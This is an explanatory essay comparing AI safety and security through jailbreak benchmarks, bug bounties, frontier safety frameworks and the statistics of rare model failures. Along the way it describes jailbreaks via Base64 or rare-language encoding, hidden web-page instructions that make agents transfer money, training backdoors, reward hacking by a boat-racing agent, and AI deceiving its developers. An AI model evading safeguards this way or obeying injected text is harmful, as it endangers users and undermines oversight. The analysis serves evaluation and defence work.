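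MLCommons' safety test excludes skilled attackers, not everyone who means harm. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes the test as mainly measuring hazardous responses to malicious or vulnerable users. A beginner who asks outright for help with a murder therefore belongs in the safety test, even though a line based on intent would make the request a security matter. A malicious expert belongs in a jailbreak test, which MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists under "Security".

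The AILuminate benchmark somewhat simplifies even the beginner. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the prompts are artificial and the test does not cover sustained interactions, whereas a real beginner can ask again after a refusal.

### The Resilience Gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced the jailbreak test in October 2025 as a draft, version 0.5. They sent each system 1,200 publicly available prompts from the safety test and recorded the share of safe replies. Then they transformed the same prompts using known attacks, whose details they keep secret, and measured the share again. They call the drop the Resilience Gap:

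Resilience Gap = share of safe replies before the attack − share of safe replies under attack

MLCommons gives the example of a model that is safe 80% of the time normally and 60% of the time under attack, a gap of 20 percentage points.

Each prompt has the same harmful aim in both rounds, since disguising a request for a bomb doesn't change what the person wants. The test therefore compares ways of asking rather than motives, and someone who sorted harms strictly by intent would have to put both rounds in the same category.

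Goel and colleagues describe the first round as showing how a system behaves with a naive, non-adversarial user. But the prompts come from material written for both of AILuminate's assumed users, so some may already be mildly adversarial. If so, the gap could understate how much worse a model does under attack than with plain requests.

Under attack, the average share of safe replies across 39 text systems fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Thirty-five systems received a lower grade, 29 by one level and six by two, and four kept their grade. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports the same counts. But MLCommons has also stated that none of the 39 "achieved a jailbreak score equal to their safety rating", which sounds as though every system was downgraded.

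Both statements can be true because each grade covers a range of percentage scores. MLCommons sets the grades by comparing a system's share of unsafe replies with that of a reference system. On the scale it published with the results, "Good" runs from 7.7% to 23.1% unsafe, "Fair" from 23.1% to 46.3%, and "Poor" above that. A system whose unsafe replies double from 10% to 20% gets a worse score but is still "Good". All 39 scores fell, but four stayed within the same grade. The five systems that went from "Good" to "Poor" must have at least doubled their share of unsafe replies.

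MLCommons calculates the Resilience Gap by averaging over a fixed list of attacks, all weighted equally, rather than searching for the most damaging one, so it does not measure worst-case risk. Suppose nine out of ten attacks never work and one always does. The model gives unsafe replies 10% of the time, which looks tolerable, but anyone who knows the attack that works will succeed every time.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They also found that weaker attacks diluted the large effect of a few strong ones, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. The gap is still useful for checking whether a developer has dealt with widely known attacks.

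### The 2026 version

MLCommons (2026) published version 0.7 in February, a method for classifying attacks that it described as "not a Benchmark release". The full version 1.0 was due in the first quarter but came out in October. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems, fewer than in 2025, but named them. All eight have publicly downloadable weights.

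| | Version 0.5, October 2025 | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text systems | 39, anonymous | 8, named |
| Hazard categories | 12 | 11 |
| Starting prompts | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe replies before attack | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe replies under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience Gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

The systems, prompts, attacks and evaluator all changed between the 2025 and 2026 tests, so Maple and colleagues warn against concluding that models became much safer in a year. The three smaller systems in the 2026 test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the 2025 result.

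Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than before it. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the evaluator may have failed to understand their replies. The results don't show which. A developer could shrink the gap between results before and under attack by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless.

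The figures for individual hazards are based on few replies. Unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category. But 24 prompts sent to eight systems produce only 192 replies, so 1.56% is three unsafe replies. Maple and colleagues also did not choose the prompts at random. They kept only those that at least two of twelve systems had answered unsafely in earlier trials, then favoured those that most systems had answered safely.

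The evaluator makes many mistakes too. When checked against human judgements, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the evaluator would then have flagged more than a third of all replies, and it flagged fewer than a fifth even under attack. Presumably the replies used for the check were harder to judge than most. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise, and withheld each system's results for individual hazards because they could not give proper margins of error.

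Specialised advice was dropped from the jailbreak test because a model in that category mainly has to warn users that its advice may be wrong. Anyone who goes to the trouble of a jailbreak is already ignoring such warnings.

More importantly, Version 1.0 does not cover long conversations, systems that use tools, or poisoned training data. It also assumes that the attacker is the user, so it would miss prompt injection through a web page that hides instructions for someone else's AI assistant. Neither the safety test nor the jailbreak test covers that kind of attack, although MLCommons has a separate group working on tests for AI agents.

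### Similar tests under different names

Other testers count resistance to jailbreaks as safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index assumes a "motivated actor", so Artificial Analysis runs models with downloadable weights without separate safety filters, as someone with their own computer could. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, so a model cannot get a top score by refusing everything.

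Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* likewise describes its results as "safety tests". It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons, which in November 2026 was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent, which they probably aren't quite.

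FAR.AI, a research organisation, ranks models on much the same ability but calls it "security". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Despite the "security" label, the announcement's subtitle describes frontier AI as "only as safe as its weakest model".

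NIST, the US standards institute, defines "model testing" and "red teaming" without classifying the results of either as a matter of safety or security. Its glossary for evaluations of AI applications lists them as two levels of testing, the first using prepared prompts and the second using adversarial ones. An application violates its guardrails if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content.

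A low jailbreak score can count against a model's safety on one website and its security on another. This does little harm to a reader who checks what the testers measured. It matters more to a company that buys a model because of its "safety" grade, since a grade under MLCommons' scheme is weak evidence of how well the model resists skilled attackers.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot write convincing letters to defraud pensioners. MLCommons would count the letters as non-violent crime and the prompt as a security problem. The obvious next step is to report the prompt to the developer's security bounty.

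For a long time, OpenAI's bug bounty did not cover jailbreaks. When the company opened the scheme in April 2023, it put the content of prompts and responses strictly out of scope, explaining that model safety problems do not fit a bug bounty because they are not individual bugs that engineers can fix directly. This reasoning has some merit. A programmer can close a hole in a login page, but the fix for a jailbreak may be further training, which might block one wording and leave another open. Maple and colleagues note that when a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody can patch all the copies centrally.

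OpenAI has since added a Safety Bug Bounty, which it says accepts "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. One accepted category is third-party prompt injection, where an attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's AI agent. SecurityWeek reports that the programme also covers harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and weaknesses in account and platform integrity.

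Prompt injection is surprising to find here because it involves an attacker, a victim and often stolen data. OpenAI's safety and security teams both assess reports and can pass them to each other, which suggests that the company expects some confusion.

OpenAI accepts reports of jailbreaks on narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes a rule that excludes jailbreaks with no "demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The researcher with the fraud letters might avoid this exclusion by showing that the letters work better than what criminals already have. OpenAI will also consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix, though for a jailbreak the fix may be harder to supply than evidence of harm.

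Google made a similar distinction when it opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. The programme excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model writes, which Google asked people to report through its products' feedback tools. But it offered rewards for attacks that make a product act against its user, such as hidden instructions that cause a home assistant to unlock a door. Microsoft's 2025 rules for its Copilot bounty excluded prompt injection that had no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Most jailbreaks fall under that exclusion, since the person who writes the prompt also reads the reply.

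These rules depend on who the victim is. A security team wants to know whether an outsider can harm a customer through the product. The pensioners who receive the fraud letters are victims too, but they may never have used the chatbot, which did what its user asked.

Anthropic set up a separate route for some jailbreaks. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its new safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak works across a whole range of forbidden questions. OpenAI has run similar contests. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten dangerous questions. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to five biological questions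 without triggering moderation.

Some jailbreaks are therefore nobody's responsibility, because some safety testers treat them as a security problem and some security bounties treat them as a safety problem. MLCommons labels jailbreaks as security, while the security programmes at OpenAI and Google excluded them. Artificial Analysis and Gray Swan do test them as safety, and the contests pay for the most dangerous ones. The jailbreaks left out are those that do real harm but do not help anyone build a weapon, as with the fraud letters.

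*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a way to avoid this sorting. It covers "flaws" in general-purpose AI rather than only security vulnerabilities, and recommends a standard report form, broad disclosure programmes, and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules. It also recommends a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. Such a system would be useful for jailbreaks, because an attack on one company's model may work on another's.

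Under such a scheme the researcher could submit the fraud prompt without first deciding whether it was a safety or a security flaw. The company would still have to decide which team should deal with it, and how urgently. A broad programme would also attract many reports of rude chatbots, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for evidence of impact.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to rank software vulnerabilities. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy. Companies could use a high score to justify urgent work on a jailbreak, whichever team received the report.

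### Jailbreaks in frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the protections a model needs before release if it could contribute to a catastrophe. These frameworks treat resistance to jailbreaks as a central part of safety.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company can argue that its safeguards are sufficient. One possible claim is that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from a model because it refuses, even when they try to jailbreak it. The framework lists jailbreak bounties and benchmarks among the possible evidence. A jailbreak that OpenAI's original security bounty would have rejected could therefore undermine the company's case for releasing a model.

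Theft of the model comes under separate security controls. Anthropic made the same division in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. The deployment standard was meant to prevent people from misusing the model to develop weapons, including through jailbreaks, and the security standard was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Both standards cover deliberate attacks, so the division depends on whether the attacker wants the model's answers or its weights, not on whether the attack is intentional.

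Developers report results in much the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a system card describing the model's testing. The card's safety chapter covers jailbreaks and prompt injection along with sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users that does not require an attacker.

The frameworks focus on catastrophic harm, so they do not settle how to treat milder jailbreaks. AILuminate's jailbreak test uses the same number of starting prompts for each of defamation, hate and indiscriminate weapons. A developer could do badly on defamation and hate without breaching a framework concerned with mass casualties, and a researcher who reported those failures might not receive a bounty.

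## The case for dividing safety from security by intent

Supporters of dividing safety from security by intent see the confusion over jailbreaks as a reason for stricter definitions. Lin and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks call for different methods, so people who blur the two may choose the wrong method. They hope a clear distinction would help funders decide what to pay for and legislators write rules that fit the risk.

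Those who divide safety from security by intent compare an AI system to a building. Structural engineers make sure the building survives a storm, while locks and guards keep intruders out. A building can be sound but easy to burgle, or well guarded but dangerously wired. Similarly, a medical AI may protect its patients' records and still give biased diagnoses.

Lin and colleagues accept that security failures can lead to safety failures and vice versa, and they want developers to manage the two together. They object only to using "safety" to mean both, as they think the *International AI Safety Report* does when it includes malicious use.

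### One word or two

Chinese engineers usually write both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. Zhao accepts that they know the difference and can often tell from context which one a colleague means. But the word becomes ambiguous in a checklist, a database field or the title of a standard, where the reader can't ask which meaning is intended.

Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already refers to the protection of people and institutions, as when an embassy and the local police hold security meetings. Zhao also considered *anfang*, which sounds natural to many engineers but makes people think of burglar alarms and video surveillance. Laws and existing standards would keep their official names, and authors would explain the new term in a note.

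In one of Zhao's examples, a carmaker argues that its driverless car has a safeguard for every hazardous situation the engineers identified. An attacker could get past the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. The safety argument would then fail because of a security threat. If the documents use *anquan* for every problem, reviewers may ask whether the list of hazards is complete without asking for evidence that the update check works.

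Some people object that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Zhao replies that causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each.

Zhao relies on examples and on research into how classification systems shape organisations, and does not count how many mistakes the single word *anquan* has caused. English has separate words for safety and security, yet MLCommons tests jailbreaks as security and Artificial Analysis tests them as safety. Having two words lets a reviewer ask for two kinds of evidence, but people still have to agree on what each word covers.

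In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the meaning of "safety" has expanded. The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the gradual expansion in the meaning of words about harm. "Bullying", for example, used to mean repeated and intentional aggression by children against those with less power. It now also covers adults shunning a colleague, and some unintentional acts.

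Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, whose usual definition of safety closely matches Guide 51's. They find that in AI the word has spread beyond harm to health, property and the environment. It now also covers milder harms, such as poorer emotional wellbeing, and problems such as systemic discrimination and the loss of human control over the future. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

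This supports the intent line less than it may seem to. Fearnley and Habli trace changes in the kind and severity of harm, not in whether anyone intended it. The definition they take from safety science does not include intent, and they list research on adversarial attacks as part of AI safety without objecting. They do not judge whether the expansion is good or bad overall, because a broader concept can draw attention to harms engineers used to overlook.

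Supporters of dividing safety from security by intent can still warn that "safety" may become too broad to guide anyone's work. But they need a separate argument for why it should exclude deliberate attack.

### When someone chooses the input

That argument comes from statistics. A failure rate describes inputs that arrive more or less by chance, and it can become useless once somebody chooses the inputs.

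Suppose engineers test a medical chatbot on 10,000 questions picked at random from those that patients ask, and none of the answers is dangerous. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each question has a probability p of getting a dangerous answer, the probability of 10,000 clean results is

(1 − p)^10,000

This is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, and lower for any higher p. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n clean tests is about 3/n.

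Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions the rule's use in emergency medicine and cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) as a seminal discussion of what can be inferred from observing zero events.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures at that limit in a billion similar uses |
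|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The limit applies only to questions like those in the test. The engineers sampled patients, so they learned little about what the chatbot would tell a poisoner. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the model and on how the testers try to cause harm, what they count as harm, which attackers they consider and how they sample.

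Now suppose the chatbot recommends a fatal dose whenever a question contains a certain odd phrase, which appears in one in a million ordinary questions. In a billion ordinary questions, it will make this mistake about 1,000 times. A regulator could compare that figure with the number of mistakes doctors make, or with the number of lives the chatbot saves, and decide whether the risk is tolerable.

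Someone who knows the phrase can make the chatbot answer with a fatal dose every time. A program that sends a million questions containing the phrase will cause a million failures, as many as a trillion ordinary questions would. The one-in-a-million failure rate is still correct for ordinary use, but it doesn't predict how many such questions the attacker will send.

We can estimate from the rate that an attacker who doesn't know the phrase and guesses at random would need about a million attempts on average. But attackers rarely have to guess at random, because they can read about other people's attacks or start from an input that nearly works and improve it.

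Lin and colleagues' checksum example shows the same thing. A common type of checksum has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so a message completely scrambled by noise has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of still matching its checksum. But a forger who computes a new checksum gets a match every time.

A message authentication code of the same length would bring the forger's chance back to about one in 4.3 billion per guess, because the forger can choose the message but not the secret key that the code depends on. A failure rate can therefore be meaningful for deliberate attacks, provided the defender controls something random that the attacker cannot see.

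Learned systems usually have no equivalent of this key. A model's weights normally stay the same between requests, so an attacker can keep trying inputs until one works. Language models choose their words partly at random, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

The authentication code also detects noise, so the sender could drop the checksum if the receiver only needs to detect damage. For the receiver to repair a damaged message, the sender needs an error-correcting code as well, and that code does nothing to stop a forger.

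Attackers also undermine backups, which safety engineers often rely on. If two cameras each miss a stop sign once in a thousand times, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it once in a million times. But if someone designs a sign to fool both cameras, the second one gives no protection against it. Engineers already have to look for shared causes of failure, such as fog that blinds both cameras, but an attacker can study the cameras to find weaknesses they share.

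### What can replace a failure rate

Cryptographers write separate requirements for what a system does with and without an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models and the agents that run on them. Completeness requires the system to do its job when nobody interferes, and security requires it to avoid bad results even when an attacker with stated powers tries to cause them.

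Villa and colleagues describe security as a game. The rules set what the attacker can do, such as reading the model's weights, adding text to a prompt or inserting training data. The attacker wins by getting a result that breaks the designers' requirements for being helpful and harmless. In cryptography, a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage in such a game. Villa and colleagues class a failure to meet the designers' requirements as a safety problem if nobody has tampered with anything.

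Villa and colleagues come close to dividing safety from security by intent, but they limit security to malicious actors other than the model itself. A model that deceived its own developer would presumably be a safety problem, even if the deception looked deliberate.

They also describe how a safety problem can become a security problem. Developers may train a model to refuse harmful requests mostly in English and other common languages. The model may understand a rare language, or text in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, without having learned to refuse harmful requests in those forms. Nobody intended this gap in the training, but an attacker can exploit it by translating or encoding a harmful request.

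Villa and colleagues give definitions and proofs about how to combine the parts of a language model system, but they don't measure how secure any particular chatbot is. They also note that no algorithm can decide in general whether an answer is correct and useful. Reasonable people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, whereas cryptographers can define a forged message exactly.

### Expertise, evidence and secrecy

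There are also practical reasons to keep the fields apart. According to Zhao, safety engineers use methods such as fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Security engineers use attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and work back to the steps that could achieve it. The diagrams look similar, but someone good at estimating how often a valve sticks may be bad at imagining what a thief would try.

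The two kinds of engineer also need different evidence. If a tester finds one input that makes a chatbot reveal patients' records, a security engineer has enough reason to fix the chatbot. A safety engineer would want to know how often patients type something similar, which the tester's discovery doesn't show. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between finding a failure and estimating its probability.

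Kaur also argues that reproducing a harmful answer gives testers strong evidence that the model can give it, but that a clean test gives them almost no evidence that a model can't give a rare harmful answer, because a model that can would probably pass too.

Accidents and attacks may also call for different rules about secrecy. Lin and colleagues cite a suggestion by Qi and colleagues that AI should learn from fields such as nuclear power, which often treat safety and security separately.

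Suppose a cooling valve sticks at a nuclear plant. Other plants with the same valve need to know, so the engineers should share the details quickly and widely. But if an inspector finds an unlocked door leading to the valve, sharing the details widely would help a saboteur find similar doors before anyone locks them. An organisation with only one rule for reporting problems would handle one of these cases badly.

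Safety information and security information overlap even in a nuclear plant. A good safety analysis identifies the equipment whose failure would overheat the reactor, and a saboteur would want that information too.

The overlap between safety and security is probably larger in AI. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how a model works can help engineers correct it and can also show attackers where it is weak. Fearnley and Habli describe traditional nuclear safety as dealing with well-understood physical processes and clear thresholds for failure. A chatbot, by contrast, accepts almost any text, so a report of an innocent user's bad experience may contain everything an attacker needs.

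### Ordinary users search too

The statistical argument treats ordinary inputs as random, but chatbot users ask for another answer, reword questions that the model refused and tell friends what worked. They are searching for inputs that get a particular result, even if they mean no harm.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used a jailbreak. They first generated one reply to each request by always choosing the most likely next word, and then generated 10,000 replies with some randomness.

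| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many replies, even a tiny error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would put about 63% of the requests in the last column even if every reply were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made such errors less often than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

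Few people would ask the same thing 10,000 times, but rewording a request can draw a harmful answer in far fewer tries. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request, none meant to trick the model being tested. When the request was a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer less than once in a million tries. For the paraphrase most likely to draw a harmful answer, the estimate was 19%.

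The experiment shows that someone can find a weak point without any skill in attacking models. It does not show how often innocent users encounter failures, because the people who send such requests may well mean harm. Other evidence is needed to determine whether ordinary conversations set off the same failures as jailbreaks.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that failures too rare to appear in development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use. If a failure happens once in a million uses, a service with a million uses a day will average one failure a day, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. In a billion uses, at least one failure is practically certain.

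If a single failure would be catastrophic, a safety engineer cannot dismiss it for being rare. The engineer has to look for the inputs that cause it, much as a security engineer would, even if no attacker will ever use the system.

### Forecasting rare failures

Testing a model a billion times before release would be expensive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate what will happen at large scale from a much smaller test.

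The method starts with the probability that a particular prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. If a prompt gets a harmful answer in 3 of 1,000 attempts, that probability is 0.3%, so a tester who tried it once would probably see nothing wrong. Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those.

Suppose the developers test 1,000 prompts. They can measure how the probability rises from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%. Then they can extend the trend to the top 0.001%, which means about one prompt in 100,000. To make the trend roughly a straight line, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

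score = −log(−log p)

A higher probability gives a higher score. They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through these points and extend it to rarer prompts. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory explains why the highest values from many distributions follow this kind of line. Engineers use the same theory to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

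Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but they are too imprecise for setting insurance premiums.

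They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt works reliably. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A developer who looked only for a reliable jailbreak would miss this risk.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because counting every possible harmful answer would have taken far more computing. Angell and colleagues reduced the computing needed for that count by altering a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly.

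Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk from prompts outside the test set, with good results. But they had split the paraphrases at random, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the test set. Forecasting the risk from new topics would probably be harder.

Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their simulated attackers as "non-adaptive", meaning that the attackers do not change their prompts in response to what the model does. The paper leaves adaptive attackers to later research. A forecast based on past jailbreaks may therefore stop being accurate when someone invents a new kind.

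Even so, the misuse forecasts are a problem for dividing safety from security strictly by intent. The prompts asked for dangerous instructions, so they would count as a security problem, where failure rates are supposed to be of little use. These rates were still useful because the prompts came from a fixed source that did not react to the model.

Kaur shows that testing with skilled attackers can also produce informative rates. If a team that breaks 90% of badly protected models and only 10% of well-protected ones fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is well protected rise ninefold. To get equally strong evidence from ordinary testing that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000, a developer would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses.

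But if the team breaks 90% of both kinds of model, its failure to break a new one is no evidence of how well protected that model is. Kaur's percentages are hypothetical. A real team would have to measure its own success rates by attacking models whose weaknesses are already known, and those rates would be weak evidence of what a more skilled team could break.

### How people choose inputs matters more than why

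The statistical argument still holds despite these replies, but it supports drawing the line in a slightly different place. Failure rates are informative when future inputs come from much the same source as the test inputs, but they become unreliable when somebody searches for inputs that make the system fail, whatever that person's motive.

| | Nobody searches for inputs that work | Somebody searches for inputs that work |
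|---|---|---|
| Nobody means harm | A car meets a snow-covered sign | Patients share a wording that gets round a refusal |
| Somebody means harm | A fraudster asks outright for a fake letter | An attacker tests sticker patterns until one fools the car |

Dividing by intent puts the top row under safety and the bottom row under security. The columns matter more to someone deciding whether to trust a failure rate. A developer could estimate how often fraudsters who ask outright will succeed, if their requests stay much the same. Failures with the patients are harder to predict, because one popular post could make a rare failure common overnight.

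Intent still helps predict which column a case falls in. People who mean harm have a reason to search for flaws, and often to search again after the developer fixes the ones they found. Snow does not shift to a different part of the sign because the software was updated. Patients who want an answer may find a new wording, but most will give up sooner than a criminal who earns money from each success.

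There is also still a good case for separate expertise, because a developer needs people who can estimate failure rates and people who can think like an attacker, and few people are good at both. But both groups can work on the same failure. When a car misreads a sign, one engineer can find out how often it happens in ordinary traffic while another finds out whether somebody could cause it at will.

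The intent line is less useful for deciding what to keep secret. Suppose a patient innocently types the odd phrase that makes the medical chatbot recommend a fatal dose, and reports the mistake. The intent line makes this a safety incident because the patient meant no harm, and in an open safety culture the developer would publish the details so that others could learn from them. But anyone who read the report could then use the phrase deliberately. The developer should fix the chatbot before publishing the details, just as the nuclear plant should lock the door.

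## The case for one field that covers both

An odd phrase that makes a medical chatbot recommend a fatal dose is dangerous whether a patient types it innocently or a poisoner types it on purpose, so perhaps one field should study both accidents and attacks. Some researchers treat safety as the wider field and count attacks among the causes of harm, while others treat security as the wider field and count unsafe AI systems among the threats to defend against.

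### Safety as the wider field

In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed security as a related field. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote after working on the earlier paper, includes attacks within safety. It divides the field into four problems. Robustness means withstanding hazards, monitoring means spotting them, and alignment means giving models goals that match human values. Systemic safety means reducing risks in a model's surroundings, such as insecure software.

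Attacks appear under all four. Robustness covers adversaries as well as freak events. Monitoring covers backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training. For example, a face recognition system might control entry to a building correctly until someone wears a particular piece of jewellery, and then let that person in. Systemic safety covers intruders who take control of a model by breaking into the ordinary software around it.

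In alignment, the AI system being trained can play the role of the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI agent that got a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Its designers had used the score as a stand-in for racing well, and training led the agent to raise its score without racing well. The same thing can happen when developers train a neural network on scores from another network. Mistakes that raise its score are rewarded, so the network being trained tends to find them, much as an attacker finds adversarial inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want scoring networks to withstand attack even when no person is attacking them.

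Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest merging research on attacks with research on rare events. A driverless car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one on somebody's shirt. They say a car built to handle the worst signs an adversary could arrange may also handle the worst that occur by chance. This depends on attacks and accidents causing similar errors.

This version of safety covers a broad range of causes, but its list leaves out fairness and privacy. Hendrycks and colleagues support research on both but treat them as related areas.

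*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, explicitly places security under safety. It defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security as protecting the system from attackers. In this account, security matters largely because a successful attack can hurt someone. For instance, if an attacker corrupts an AI agent's memory, the agent may make dangerous decisions based on a false history.

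The framework gives two examples of an agent harming its user. In one, the user asks the agent to plan the day efficiently, and it cancels a doctor's appointment to make room for work. In the other, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to transfer money and makes the transfer. Both are safety failures because they harm the user, but only the transfer is also a security failure.

The researchers start from the harm because a weakness in one component of an agent system can cause harm elsewhere in it. For that reason, they consider CVSS, the scoring system security teams use, suitable for ordinary software vulnerabilities but insufficient for agents. For example, a tool that passes on unchecked text may look like a minor problem until the agent acts on that text several steps later.

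### Security as the wider field

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, approaches the question from security. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) begins with the claim that every security system eventually fails. (The second author appears to be Microsoft's spellchecker.) People can usually live with such failures. For example, a bank that loses card numbers can cancel the cards and fix the flaw. Cybersecurity therefore aims to reduce the number of successful attacks.

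With a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, people might not get a second attempt at making it safe. Yampolskiy therefore wants AI safety to ensure that "zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms", though he believes nobody can achieve this.

The attacks could come from the AI as well as from people. Yampolskiy compares making an AI safe to making a human being safe. After thousands of years of laws, education and religion, people still take bribes, deceive others and put their own interests first. An AI with at least human intelligence might do the same, so Yampolskiy considers AI safety at least partly an adversarial field, like cryptography. The paper also repeats an earlier argument that a safety mechanism works only if it can resist malevolent people.

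Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, later said this defined AI safety as "an extreme subset of cybersecurity". That goes further than Yampolskiy's comparison supports. The comparison shows that some safety failures would be far less tolerable than ordinary security failures, but not that every safety problem involves an attack.

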